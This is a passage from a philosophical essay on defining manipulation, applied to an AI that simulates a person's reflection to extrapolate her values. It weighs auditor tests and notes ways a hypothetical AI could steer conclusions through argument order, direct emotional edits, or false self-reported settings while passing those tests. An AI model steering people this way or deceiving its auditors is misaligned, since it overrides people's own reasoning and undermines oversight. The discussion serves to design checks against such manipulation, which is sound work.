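Once someone has decided what the disclosure will contain, the auditors can restart the saved states, try the different forms and compare the conclusions without any view about the distant future. Deciding what to include is harder. Susser and colleagues describe a dilemma about privacy notices, which either leave out relevant information to stay short or overwhelm people by including everything. The full record of a fifty-year reflection would overwhelm anyone, so someone has to select from it.

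To help select what to disclose, the AI can also rerun the reflection with one feature changed at a time and report each feature that alters the conclusion. It would probably report the order of the arguments and leave out the colour of Ana's walls. It would also report every argument that convinced her, since she might have concluded otherwise without it, but this does no harm because Ana can sort the good reasons from the rest herself. A bigger problem is that some features may alter the conclusion only in combination. Thirty features with two settings each have more than a billion combinations, so the AI has to guess which are worth trying.

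An auditor also has to describe what the reruns show. Suppose they show that Ana was convinced only when the argument came from one particular speaker, a neighbour and retired doctor who sounded like Ana's late aunt. Ana may think she was right to listen if the disclosure describes the speaker as a retired doctor, but decide she was merely being sentimental if it mentions the aunt. Two auditors can agree about every rerun and still disagree about whether Ana needs to hear about the resemblance, because one thinks it would explain her change of mind and the other thinks it would only embarrass her into changing it back.

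## Influence that bypasses reason

Many people would object to the doctor's resemblance to Ana's aunt even if Ana knew about it. The sound of a speaker's voice has nothing to do with whether future people count, so the voice seems to get around her reason. Philosophers often describe manipulation as influence that "bypasses" the target's reason. The idea suits extrapolation, since the AI simulates Ana's reflection to find out where her own reasoning would lead. But "bypass" can mean at least three things.

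### Three readings

On the *strict reading*, an influence bypasses reason only if it works without any deliberation. The usual example is subliminal advertising. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed that cinema-goers bought more snacks and drinks when he flashed messages such as "Drink Coca Cola" on the screen for a thirtieth of a second at a time. The philosopher Eric Cave writes in *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation* that the study was a hoax, but that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States banned the practice within a few years anyway. People probably exaggerate the power of hypnosis and conditioning too, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If these methods worked as people imagine, they would change what someone does without any deliberation.

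Cave has also applied the idea to unconscious motives. He calls a person's conscious attitudes in favour of something her *concerns*, and defines *motive manipulation* as influence that works through unconscious motives instead. Gorin (2014) retells one of Cave's examples in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* Someone has grudgingly agreed to go to a play, and halfway there he sets off his companion's compulsion to check the stove, so they turn back and miss the play. Cave does not claim that all manipulation works like this.

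An influence can also escape the target's conscious attention while they deliberate, as the order of the arguments does with Ana. This *covert reading* of bypassing reason leads back to hidden influence and the disclosure test.

On the *loose reading*, an influence bypasses reason if it adds something non-rational to the target's deliberation, whether or not she notices. The encyclopedia quotes Joseph Raz, who wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". On this reading, the aunt's voice would bypass Ana's reason even after Ana had learned about it.

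### Too strict or too loose

The strict reading excludes nearly everything people ordinarily call manipulation. When Irving charms Tonya, nags her or makes her feel guilty, she still considers what to do, so none of his tactics would count as manipulation.

The loose reading has the opposite problem: it counts too much as manipulation. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to people may tell a smoker nothing new, but according to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that they are manipulative. The same goes for the Golden Rule, which asks people to imagine being on the receiving end of what they plan to do. Even someone who dresses up for a job interview is trying to make an impression that reveals little about what they are usually like.

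For extrapolation, the Golden Rule is the most important of these cases. The AI might ask Ana to imagine growing up four centuries from now, living with the damage people are doing today. She probably could not reflect properly on duties to future people without imagining something like this, but a test based on the loose reading would forbid the request because it works on her feelings more than on her beliefs.

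An obvious repair is to widen "reason" to include emotion. Some philosophers would welcome this anyway, because they think it is a mistake to separate the two sharply. But not every appeal to emotion would then be acceptable, and someone would have to decide which are. Ana's pity for a child in the distant future may be a response to something that matters, while her guilt when a friend nags her may not be. According to the encyclopedia, deciding which appeals are acceptable is very close to answering the question that the idea of bypassing was supposed to answer. In a simulation, the AI would make that decision, so the test would be judgment-dependent.

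### Sunstein's "sufficiently"

Cass Sunstein, one of the two inventors of "nudges", has proposed a middle way. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2016) counts a statement or action as manipulative when it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". In a draft from the previous year, Sunstein (2015) explains that without "sufficiently" the definition would be far too broad. It might cover a friend who describes an option in a cheerful voice, or a politician who argues for same-sex marriage by describing the lives of same-sex couples. He treats manipulation as a matter of degree and wants an objective standard, based on whether the influencer did engage the target's capacities, whatever the target believes.

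Sunstein's own verdicts suggest how much the word leaves open to judgment. Suppose officials warn people that their risk of dying from heart disease will triple unless they change some habit, when it will rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. Sunstein considers this mildly manipulative. If officials stress how much money people will lose by wasting energy, rather than how much they could gain by saving it, he thinks there is a good argument that this is not manipulative, since people can still assess the overall effects. The cases differ because "triple" leaves out the tiny starting figure, but another careful person could easily reverse either verdict.

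Auditors could try to make "sufficiently" measurable. Sunstein points to one way when he discusses graphic warnings on cigarette packets. He asks what people understand after seeing them, and says that if understanding improves, there is a good argument that the warnings do not manipulate. An AI could quiz Ana on the four arguments after she has heard them, and the auditors would agree on her score. But she might get full marks whichever order she heard them in, and then both +1.125 and −1.125 would pass the test.

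Another way is to separate the effect of the arguments on her total from the effect of their order. Suppose Ana hears three arguments for the view and one against. Her four weights average 0.46875. If every argument had that weight, her total would be (3 − 1) × 0.46875 = +0.9375. Any difference between this and her actual total is due to the order.

| Place of the opposing argument | Ana's total | Due to the arguments | Due to the order |
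|---|---|---|---|
| first | −0.125 | +0.9375 | −1.0625 |
| second | +0.875 | +0.9375 | −0.0625 |
| third | +1.375 | +0.9375 | +0.4375 |
| fourth | +1.625 | +0.9375 | +0.6875 |

The auditors could require the arguments to contribute more than the order does. This rule would let the AI put the opposing argument anywhere but first, which seems about right, because the conclusion reverses only when that argument comes first. In the original case, with two arguments on each side, the arguments cancel out and Ana's total comes entirely from the order, so the auditors would reject all 24 orders.

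This is better than the quiz, but it assumes that reason alone would give every argument the same weight, and the records cannot show whether it would.

In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Sunstein doubts that a single definition will cover every case. He offers two different accounts and says there are others. In the opening chapter, *Defining Manipulation*, he suggests a wording without "sufficiently", on which manipulation is influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". Tricks and hidden influences easily fit this definition, since both are disrespectful. But disrespect is even harder to find in the records of a simulation than insufficient engagement is.

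An approximate definition may be good enough for Sunstein's purpose. In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, another chapter of the book, he argues that we should now recognize a moral right not to be manipulated. He is more cautious about a legal right, which could easily be vague or too broad, and would probably start by banning the most egregious practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time. An AI could keep a short list of banned methods, perhaps subliminal cues, conditioning and exhaustion, and auditors could check the records for them. But the AI, unlike a legislature, has to decide at least one doubtful case, because it must choose some order for Ana's arguments.

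One of Sunstein's objections to manipulation, in *Manipulation As Theft* (2022), is that people are likely to know things about their own lives that outsiders do not. The 2015 draft accordingly concludes that, on grounds of welfare alone, a benign manipulator who knew everything relevant and never made a mistake would deserve celebration. Even an AI with a detailed model of Ana lacks the knowledge that would excuse steering her, because it is simulating her reflection to find out what she would want.

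### Manipulation that depends on reason

Gorin argues that manipulation need not bypass reason. In his example *Election*, Jones is running for President and needs the votes of religious conservatives. He is very sceptical about God and Scripture, but he quotes the Bible at his public appearances. Voters infer that he is like them, and some vote for him because of it. Jones has plausibly manipulated these voters, yet his plan would fail if they could not reason. He gives them an apparent reason to vote for him and relies on them to draw the inference.

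The best reply is that Jones *subverted* the voters' reason instead of bypassing it. The voters did reason, but he led them to a choice they probably would not have made with better information. Gorin takes this reply seriously and looks for a definition of subversion that covers all the cases.

A manipulator may subvert reason by causing a mental state that stops it from working properly, as when officials frighten the public to get a security law passed. But some manipulators only exploit a weakness that is already there. Gorin describes a doctor who does not intend to give an expensive treatment to Ms. Jackson, a ninety-year-old patient who is adamant about having it. He tells her truthfully that 10% of patients do not survive the treatment, rather than that 90% do, and she decides it is too risky. The doctor has not made her panic or set off a compulsion, and she can still deliberate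 as well as before.

Perhaps, then, someone subverts another person's reason whenever he keeps it from serving that person's own ends. Ms. Jackson wants every chance of a longer life, so this definition covers her case. It does not cover the case of Jacques, who believes that life would not be worth living if there were no God. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, presents him with the most powerful arguments he can find against God's existence. After reflection, Jacques accepts them and kills himself. James has helped Jacques reason correctly from what he already believed.

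A defender of the account could say that the real function of reason is to respond to whatever good reasons there are, and that Jacques had no good reason to die. Gorin responds with the example of a presidential candidate called Green, who cares only about global warming. She finds out which policies on other issues are popular, argues for them persuasively, and wins. If those policies are also the right ones, the people who voted for her because of them had good reasons. Gorin still thinks she acted manipulatively, because she chose the policies only for their popularity.

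If Gorin is right about Green, the bypassing account fails as a general definition, whichever version of the reply we accept. But Green's case matters little for an AI that simulates human reflection. If the AI gives Ana only sound arguments and she concludes what they support, the AI's motives don't make her conclusion any worse. Ms. Jackson's case is much closer to Ana's. Both hear only true statements, and both would have decided differently if someone had arranged the same information differently.

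Subversion also gives the AI less guidance than bypassing did. Applying the last definition requires someone to say what good reasons there are. So does applying Gorin's later account, on which manipulation deliberately fails to track reasons.

### Running the tests on Ana

The AI can test the strict reading by checking whether an influence still works on someone who cannot deliberate. It makes two copies of Ana and exposes both to the influence. One copy is free to think, and the other has to do mental arithmetic that takes up all her attention. If the busy copy changes her mind as much as the free one, the influence does not depend on deliberation, so it fails the test.

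This is an operational test, and it would catch a flashed message if flashed messages worked. But every order of Ana's arguments passes, because a copy who is too busy to take in any arguments has nothing to weigh, so her total stays at 0. Most lies pass too, since the target has to take in a lie before it can mislead her. The test also flags some harmless influences. Sunstein mentions that some judgments are properly automatic, such as an immediate attraction to certain foods. If Ana tastes a mango while doing her sums and finds that she likes it, the test flags this as manipulation, although nobody has manipulated her.

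For the loose reading, programmers could list permitted mental processes in advance, such as noticing a fact, drawing an inference, checking two beliefs for consistency, and weighing one consideration against another. The AI would label every step of the simulated reflection, and an influence would pass if every step that contributed to the conclusion was on the list. As with the Golden Rule, the programmers would have to decide whether "imagining how someone else feels" belongs there.

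Even without emotions, the result depends on how the AI labels the steps. Each of Ana's arguments engages her reason, and the AI could record four times that she weighed a consideration, which the list permits. It could describe the same steps just as accurately by recording that she multiplied the strength of the second argument by 0.5 because it came second, and the strength of the third by 0.25 because it came third. No sensible list would permit this second description.

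With the coarse labels, the AI can lead Ana to either +1.125 or −1.125. With the fine labels, both conclusions fail, and so does almost any other conclusion she reaches by weighing one thing after another, because she favours what she hears early. She could hardly reflect at all unless the AI first removed that habit. With even finer labels, a human-like mind consists of neurons firing, and no single firing is rational.

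### Why direct edits fail

Removing that habit would be a direct edit, and a test for bypassing reason should reject direct edits first.

1. A direct edit changes a mental state without giving the person a reason.
2. An influence that changes someone's mental state without giving them a reason bypasses their reason.
3. A test based on the bypassing account rejects every influence that bypasses reason.
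4. Extrapolation calls for some direct edits.

It follows that the test rejects part of the procedure it was supposed to protect.

The first premise is a definition, so one can only dispute whether a particular change fits it. Cave's account supports the second, at least where the mental state is a motive. Following Derek Parfit, Cave holds that someone changes a motive rationally if she does so in response to beliefs that would, if true, give her reasons for the change. An influencer bypasses her rationality if he changes her motives by means that preclude such a response. Cave's main example is a pickup artist who asks a waitress about past attractions and then uses hypnosis and conditioning to attach those feelings to himself. He doesn't try to make her believe anything. The AI likewise gives Fred no belief, true or false, when it lowers his hatred of Steve.

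Cave's definition is deliberately narrow. It excludes instilling false beliefs and getting someone to give a consideration more weight than it merits, because in both cases the target still responds to apparent reasons. By this definition, the AI bypasses Fred's reason when it calms him down, but not Ana's when it puts the favourable arguments first. These results are nearly the opposite of what one would want for extrapolation.

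One might deny that the AI changes Fred's motives, since it only turns down an emotion he already has. Cave's discussion of Pat and Sam may seem to support this objection. Pat has resolved to abstain from sex with Sam for a month, and Sam overcomes the resolution with charm and touch. Cave concedes that his account does not explain what is wrong with this seduction, because Sam only amplifies a desire Pat already has. But he also says that Sam gives Pat reasons, which the AI does not do for Fred.

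A test could drop the third premise and treat bypassing as a warning sign instead of grounds for rejection. Cave himself thinks bypassing always involves something wrongful, but that other considerations can outweigh this. The AI would then need a second rule for deciding when they do so.

The fourth premise applies to less of the procedure than it might seem. The AI can let people know more by showing them evidence instead of inserting beliefs. Making them think faster changes them without giving them a reason, but it improves a capacity and need not push them towards a particular view. Cave observes that a ban on everything that bypasses someone's capacity to act on reasons would also rule out anaesthetics before surgery. The remaining idealization is that people become "more the people we wished we were". Simulated people could work on their characters over many years, but when the AI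 alters an emotion for them, as it does with Fred, the conflict is real.

### Whether the person wanted the edit

Defenders of the edit can point out that Fred himself hopes to hate nobody one day. Gorin mentions the philosopher Alfred Mele's example of Beth, an academic whose dean wants her to work harder. The dean hires psychologists to brainwash her into working hard and to eradicate whatever values were holding her back. The case would look quite different if Beth had always longed to be industrious and had asked for the psychologists herself.

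In a similar example from Sunstein's draft, an alcoholic tells his wife to use any technique, including manipulation, to help him stop drinking. Sunstein still calls this manipulation, though he holds that the man's consent justifies it. In a reply to commentators, *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, he insists on separating what manipulation is, what is wrong with it, and when it might be justified. Fred's hope may justify the edit, but it does not show that the edit engages his reason.

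The reply works better if Fred's reasoning comes before the edit. Suppose Fred reads the printout of his emotions, concludes that hatred is distorting his judgment, and asks the AI to lower it. He is changing his own motive in response to beliefs that favour the change, much as if he had decided to take a pill. By Cave's definition, nobody has bypassed his reason. The test could therefore permit an edit that the simulated person requested after considering it, and the records would show whether he had done so.

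In Yudkowsky's example, however, Fred never asks for such influence. The AI relies on his general hope of not hating anyone, but he could have that hope without wanting to stop hating Steve *before* he decides what Steve deserves. Sunstein warns that consent is a weaker justification when the influencer only infers it and may be wrong, and that it may then make sense to insist on explicit consent. A simulating AI can easily ask Fred for his consent, though how much his advance approval proves is a separate question.

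### Whether the edit removes an obstacle

The other defence is that hatred was stopping Fred from reasoning, so the edit restored his ability to reason. Gorin describes a comparable case, in which a severely depressed patient struggles to make the decision that her own considered judgments support. Her doctor presents the options in a way that exploits the framing effect, and she makes that decision. Gorin thinks the framing stands in for the reasoning that depression has impaired. He still calls it manipulation, but he does not think it is even slightly wrong, because the patient was not responding adequately to reasons and the decision is a good one from her own point of view.

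Cave would disagree. He considers the objection that non-rational influence sometimes leaves people better able to manage their own motives, and answers that such influence still fails to respect their capacity to do so. But his argument is about how to treat people, and it is unclear whether it applies to a model of a person. For extrapolation, it matters more whether the edited Fred's conclusion is still Fred's.

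Gorin's two conditions fit Fred fairly well. His hatred leads him to rationalize, and he already believes hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, so sparing Steve is the right decision by his own standards. The defence is much weaker when the person has no settled judgment that could identify the obstacle. Suppose the AI decides that Ana's attachment to people close to her keeps her from thinking clearly, and weakens it until the argument about stronger duties to them has half its strength. Even if she then weighs all four arguments equally, her total is 1 + 1 − 0.5 − 1 = +0.5, and she accepts the view. An AI that regarded her pity for people in pain as the obstacle could instead halve the strength of the argument about future pain and get −0.5, and she would be thinking calmly after either edit.

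The auditors could ask for independent evidence that an edit removes an obstacle. They might test whether the calmer Fred remembers the facts about Steve more accurately, leaves less out when he repeats Steve's side of the story, and makes fewer mistakes in logic puzzles about people he dislikes. They would agree on most of these scores. But an edit that improves someone's accuracy can also change their values. Whatever makes Fred calm enough to remember the facts might also make him care less about the people Steve hurts, and the auditors could not detect this from good scores.

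The AI could avoid the problem by making only the edits that people request after considering them. It then couldn't change Fred if he read the printout, still wanted Steve dead, and refused the edit. Since Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, the AI could at least report that his volition is muddled.

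## Trickery judged by the influencer's own standards

The candidate Jones quotes the Bible to religious voters although he is very sceptical about it, so he gives them a reason to support him that he does not accept himself. Philosophers who defend *trickery* accounts think this mismatch makes him a manipulator. Their test is whether he tried to leave the voters with beliefs, desires or feelings that he himself considers faulty, not whether he hid his influence or whether the voters reasoned.

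### Levers and their settings

Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) starts from eight cases that seem to have little in common. Iago feeds Othello misleading evidence that his wife is unfaithful. Satan reminds the fasting Christ that he could turn stones into bread. A man sulks until his friend gives in. According to an old story, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's students paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. Noggle argues that in each case someone tries to lead another person astray. He compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings, and defines manipulative action as an attempt to move someone's levers further from those settings.

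| Mental state | Its norm | A way to make someone break it |
|---|---|---|
| belief | it should be true | lying |
| attention | it should go to what is true and relevant to the decision | raising red herrings, or flooding someone with detail |
| desire | the strongest should be for what the person thinks she has most reason to do | tempting or conditioning her |
| emotion | it should fit the facts, and make things stand out only as much as they matter | stirring up anger at a friend who had to cancel a picnic, when only regret fits |

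On this account, whether an influence is manipulative depends less on the method than on whether the influencer thinks it moves someone toward or away from the appropriate response. Someone who describes starving children in vivid detail is manipulating you if he thinks the description will make you sadder than their plight warrants. If he thinks you are not yet sad enough, he is using moral persuasion. The account can therefore accommodate the Golden Rule. An AI that asks Ana to imagine growing up four centuries from now does not manipulate her, provided it thinks the pity she will feel is appropriate. The account also permits the direct edit to Fred if the AI believes he hates Steve more than the facts justify.

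Noggle has to choose whose standard determines the ideal settings because, as he points out, reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance, and nobody has an algorithm for relevance. He considers using the objectively correct settings, or the ones the target believes in, but chooses the settings that the influencer thinks are right for the target. One reason is that lying also depends on what the speaker believes. A man who says what he believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true, and an eccentric who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is not lying. The other reason is that people should be able to tell when they are breaking a rule, and an influencer can be sure only of his own opinion about what is good for the target.

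Dunstan (2023), in *Manipulation and Influence*, adds that scholars once taught that health depends on a balance of blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile. They were wrong, but it would be odd to say that they manipulated their apprentices. Religions also contradict one another, so at least some sincere missionaries would be manipulators under an objective standard.

Claudia Mills had proposed a narrower version in *Politics and Manipulation* (1995). In the passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the manipulator knowingly offers "bad reasons, disguised as good". This fits Jones well but, according to Noggle, it fits sulking and conditioning less well, because the influencer may offer no reasons at all. Mills's version would be enough for an AI that only presented arguments, but one that also edits emotions needs the broader account.

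### The sincerity test

Using the account as a test requires comparing the beliefs, values and focus of attention that the AI induces in the simulated person with the AI's own.

1. Before the run, the AI records its own settings: which statements it thinks are true, how much weight each argument deserves, and how strongly someone in the target's position should feel about each fact. The auditors seal the record so that the AI cannot adjust it later.
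2. The AI lists the influences it could use and predicts where each would leave the target.
3. The auditors measure how far each predicted state lies from the AI's own settings. They flag the chosen influence if another on the list would have left the target closer.
4. The auditors then check whether the AI relied on the shortfall. They give it a model of the target on whom the influence would not have that effect, and let it choose again. If its choice changes, the shortfall was part of its plan.

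The third step needs a stricter baseline than Ana having heard nothing. Against that baseline, almost any order of the arguments would look good, because she has gained several true beliefs. The fourth step is necessary because Noggle defines manipulation as an attempt. A doctor may know that bad news will cause more panic than it should, but she does not tell the patient in order to cause the panic.

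Noggle admits that outsiders can rarely apply his account. Suppose Smith makes Jones angry. To tell whether Smith manipulated Jones, an outsider must know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and what effect Smith expects to have. Noggle concludes that people should examine their own intentions, and that blame and punishment are of little use.

Simulation makes this easier. The AI's model of the target contains her present state, and its predictions are recorded, so the auditors can read off two of Smith's three opinions. The AI's own settings are harder to establish, because it could record false ones, even in a sealed record. The auditors could ask for its opinion of the same arguments in other settings, where it has no reason to think of Ana, and look for contradictions. They could also search its internal computations for signs of what it believes,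 but they would have to tell whether the AI itself thinks an argument is weak or only represents other people as thinking so.

Even an honest AI might describe itself wrongly. Dunstan gives the example of Joe, who undermines his wife's confidence for years and denies that he is manipulating her. He realizes only later, in counselling, that he did it to feel stronger. Dunstan argues that Joe had a manipulative intention all along without being aware of it. If so, the AI's report of its intentions is not enough, and someone needs access to the AI itself. The fourth step requires permission to rerun the AI's choices, and reading its computations also requires access to its internal workings. The developer would have both, but outside auditors would need the developer's agreement.

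### Three sincere AIs and one Ana

Every statement Ana hears is true, so the AI does not violate the norm for belief. The problem is her attention. She gives the first argument eight times as much weight as the fourth, and the AI knows this, even if it thinks every argument is sound. The share of her total weight that goes to the two favourable arguments depends on the order:

| Pattern | Share on the favourable arguments | Ana's conclusion |
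|---|---|---|
| for, for, against, against | 80% | accepts |
| for, against, for, against | 67% | accepts |
| for, against, against, for | 60% | accepts |
| against, for, for, against | 40% | rejects |
| against, for, against, for | 33% | rejects |
| against, against, for, for | 20% | rejects |

If the AI thinks all four arguments deserve equal weight, its own setting is 50%. No order produces exactly 50%, but the third and fourth patterns come closest. Those two patterns cover 8 of the 24 orders, and the auditors flag the other 16.

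Suppose the AI used the first pattern, and the auditors now show it a model of Ana who weighs everything equally. If it had put the favourable arguments first to win her agreement, it no longer has a reason to prefer that order, so its choice may well change. An AI that had ordered the arguments alphabetically would choose the same order again. On Noggle's account, the first AI manipulated Ana and the second did not, which seems fair. But Ana's total is the same either way, so the third step matters more than the fourth for extrapolation.

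Next, suppose the AI is convinced that future people count as much as present ones. It thinks each favourable argument deserves a weight of 1.5 and each opposing one a weight of 1, so its own setting gives the favourable side 3 out of 5, or 60%. If it uses the first pattern, Ana reaches a conclusion that the AI considers true, but she gives the favourable side 80%, which the AI considers too much. In a note on this kind of case, Noggle says that someone who leads another person through a faulty state towards an ideal one still manipulates her, though the result may sometimes justify the manipulation.

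Klenk is less sure in *Interpersonal Manipulation*. In his example, Kelly thinks people should believe only what their own evidence supports. All the evidence Bart can accept favours Trump, so Kelly uses Bart's enthusiasm for donkeys to convince him to vote for Biden. Klenk stipulates that Biden is the right choice and that ample evidence supports him. Kelly breaks his own norm for belief, but Klenk doubts whether this counts as manipulation. Noggle's stricter verdict is safer for extrapolation, because an AI that is allowed to use any route to a conclusion it considers true doesn't need to simulate Ana's reflection.

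The convinced AI can pass by using the pattern "for, against, against, for", which leads Ana to give the favourable side exactly 60% and accept the view. An AI that thinks the *opposing* arguments deserve a weight of 1.5 has a setting of 40%. It passes with "against, for, for, against", and Ana rejects the view. Both AIs are sincere, and neither could have brought her closer to what it thinks is right, yet they lead her to opposite conclusions.

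### Aims and side effects

Klenk mainly objects that manipulators often don't intend anyone to make a mistake. A school cafeteria manager puts healthy food where students will notice it because he wants them to eat it. They may choose it for a poor reason, but Klenk regards this as at most a side effect that the manager accepts. By the same reasoning, the AI that puts the favourable arguments first aims only to get Ana's agreement, and her faulty weighing of the arguments is a side effect.

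A defender can answer that the manager's plan depends on the students' habits of attention. If they noticed all the food equally, he would have no reason to care where he put it. Klenk could correctly respond that the manager would be just as happy if they ate salad for good reasons. But the auditors can test whether his plan depends on the faulty process, and that may be enough for a safety rule, whatever he would have preferred.

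Pressure is harder to explain this way. In another of Klenk's cases, Mark tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the food he has cooked. Klenk thinks this is clearly manipulative, but he does not see which norm Mark wants Carola to break. Noggle's example of sulking suggests an answer. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing a restaurant, and Hansel sulks when it is her turn so that she will give his preference more weight than he knows it deserves. Mark may likewise want Carola to give his threat more weight than it deserves. But this answer fails if Carola believes him, because she is then right to take the threat very seriously. Noggle has since extended his account to treat giving in to pressure as a kind of mistake.

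Klenk also mentions politicians who use good arguments or justified anger for their own ends. These cases count against trickery as a general definition of manipulation, but they matter less for extrapolation, as does Gorin's case of the candidate Green. Klenk's broader complaint is that trickery accounts focus on a particular bad intention, when they should focus on what manipulators fail to care about.

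### Sincere zealots

Noggle accepts that a zealot who spreads his errors in good faith passes the sincerity test. He says that a racist who stirs up racial fear, and sincerely thinks the fear appropriate, is not manipulating anyone. Noggle considers racism a different vice from manipulation. He adds that the sincere racist's conduct may be worse than manipulation by someone who only pretends to be a racist, because the sincere racist holds those beliefs.

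That is a good reply for classifying wrongdoing, but an extrapolation has a different purpose, and it goes wrong whether the influencer was wicked or merely mistaken. A separate truth check would catch an AI that taught Ana that the earth is flat, but the auditors have no similar check for values.

Mistaken values can have a very large effect, because the test permits every step towards the AI's own view and flags only steps towards views the AI considers worse. Imagine a million people whose views on a moral question range from −1 to +1, and an AI that sincerely holds a view of +0.8. In each round, the AI discusses the question with everyone and halves their distance from its own view. After five rounds, all their views lie between 0.74 and 0.81. If the AI's view was mistaken, they now all share the mistake, but the auditors find no insincerity and CEV would treat the result as strong agreement.

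Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, shows that bad standards also produce false alarms. He describes a racist school principal who thinks one of his students belongs to an inferior group and should be afraid of the principal's own group. When he speaks to her with contempt to deepen her insecurity, he is moving her towards what he sincerely thinks is her ideal state, so on Noggle's account he is not manipulating her. One day, out of professional habit, he is helpful and respectful instead. He still thinks this is bad for her, so the account seems to imply that he is now manipulating her. Similarly, an AI with terrible values might have learned to present evidence fairly, and the test would flag this as manipulation.

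Werner's most extreme character is Egon, who believes that other people's minds are in their ideal state when they serve Egon's interests. On this account, he can lie and flatter in pursuit of those interests without ever manipulating anyone. Werner observes that the more self-serving someone's idea of what is good for others, the less often he counts as manipulative, although one would expect the opposite. An AI less selfish than Egon could also benefit from this, if it merely thought that people ought to trust AIs more than they do.

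A defender could say that manipulation requires a guilty mind, which Egon lacks. Werner answers that a guilty mind could be one condition among several. He also discusses a compromise from a 2018 paper by Noggle, who suggested judging individuals by their own standards but using objective ones for public policy, such as whether doctors may nudge patients. Werner complains that this leaves two concepts of manipulation with no systematic link. The compromise is still attractive for CEV, since writing rules for an AI is much more like making policy than like judging someone's character. But anyone who accepts it for that reason has given up the influencer's standard for CEV.

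### Arguing the other side

A conscientious AI may also fail the test. Suppose it thinks the two arguments against counting future people equally are worth almost nothing, while Ana would give them full strength. If it argues for them as persuasively as it can to give her a fair hearing, it moves her attention away from what it considers right. On Mills's account, it offers reasons it considers bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Keith Dowding's ideal conditions for democratic persuasion similarly exclude appeals to reasons that the persuader does not accept. An AI that followed this rule could give Ana only its own side.

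Mills's manipulator *disguises* his bad reasons, so the AI could instead tell Ana that it is presenting the best case for a view it rejects. This would be honest, but it would also tell her what the AI thinks. Suppose Ana weighs all four arguments equally and, on learning this, halves the strength of the two that the AI rejects. Her total goes from 0 to 1 + 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = +1, so the AI's disclosure alone has decided the question. The AI could have someone else present the opposing case, such as a simulated neighbour who sincerely believes it, but the AI would still have chosen the presenter.

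A better solution is for the AI to adopt a norm about procedure, such as that Ana should attend to the best arguments on each side, whatever the AI thinks of them. Presenting both sides fairly would then move her towards the AI's ideal for her, so the test would permit it. Noggle's account allows this because it uses the settings that the influencer thinks are right for the target, which need not match the influencer's own state of mind.

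### What is ideal for Ana

However, Werner argues that the phrase "right for the target" hides a problem even for an influencer who sincerely wants to avoid manipulation. Under the account, he has to follow ideals he endorses himself and also judge what is good for the target. If he asks what he would find ideal in her place but otherwise unchanged, he might ignore her needs and commitments. If he asks what he would find ideal if he shared all her values, he is no longer using his own. Werner thinks the account gives him no way to choose a point between these extremes, because it doesn't specify what is really good for her.

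This gap in the theory is a practical problem for an AI that simulates people's reflection. If it judges Ana's attention by its own opinion of the arguments, her simulated reflection will tend to reach that same opinion. If it uses her present standards, it has to accept her habit of favouring whatever she hears first, at least until she notices and rejects it. The standard she would hold after good reflection might be best, but the AI won't have it until the simulation is over.

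The AI can still run the test with whatever settings it has. Auditors who disagree about the distant future could agree on the result, provided they have enough access to know what the AI believes, because they would only be checking whether it had followed its own standard of correctness. They could also require the AI to publish its settings beforehand. The real Ana could then see that an AI set to 60% concluded that she accepts the view, and that another set to 40% concluded that she rejects it. This would tell her what the two AIs think about future people, but not which conclusion, if either, is hers.

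## Influence that induces real mistakes

Two AIs can both pass the sincerity test while leading Ana to opposite conclusions, although at least one of them is wrong about the arguments. Some philosophers therefore judge an influence by the mistakes it actually causes, whatever the influencer believes. On such an account, a racist who stirs up fear in good faith is a manipulator, because the fear is unwarranted. Werner's racist principal does not manipulate his student on the day he treats her with respect, even though he thinks that treating her this way is bad for her.

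### Five definitions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes several definitions that tie manipulation to worse reasoning. In Jason Hanna's 2015 definition, which may cover only some kinds of manipulation, someone intentionally influences the target by nonrational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse". The influencer must use these means on purpose but need not think that they make the deliberation worse. Hanna also favors an objective standard for what counts as a faulty mental state.

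Anne Barnhill's 2014 definition of manipulation adds a condition about self-interest. She defines it as "directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions" so that she falls short of the ideals for them, in a way that usually doesn't serve her self-interest or probably won't in the situation at hand. Barnhill's workshop draft *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* explains why she wants the condition. A president is unsure about starting a war, and his adviser tells him that looking tough will get him re-elected. The president invades for that reason, which is far too selfish, but Barnhill thinks the adviser has only given him information and advice, not manipulated him. A father who makes his daughter feel excessively guilty about a holiday does manipulate her. The adviser and the father both lead someone into error, but only the president's error serves the person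 who makes it.

The two clauses about self-interest come from another example, in which the adviser stirs up the president's malice towards his opponent. Cool, controlled malice typically helps a politician, so Barnhill doesn't count stirring it up as manipulation. She does count it if the adviser secretly works for the opponent and knows that voters will dislike what they see. In the draft, she measures errors by the manipulator's ideals. The 2014 definition doesn't specify whose ideals count, and it requires a real mistake only if one takes the ideals to be the correct ones.

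In 2018, Moti Gorin defined manipulation as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons". His working draft *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation* describes three ways this can happen. The influencer may believe that the target has no good reason to do what he wants. He may believe that she has good reasons but not be moved by them. Or he may be moved by her reasons but choose his method only because it works, as when a son pretends to be his dead father so that his mother, who has dementia, will go to hospital.

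Gorin illustrates the second way with someone who plans to tell you an egregious lie in two months. Until then, he gives you sensible advice and sound arguments to win your trust. Gorin thinks this person is manipulating you all along, although you end up with the beliefs you would have if you were ideally informed and rational. So Gorin's account doesn't require the target to make a mistake. It belongs in this section because it explains manipulation by its relation to reasons, but in the draft, whether influence counts as manipulation often depends on what the influencer believes those reasons are.

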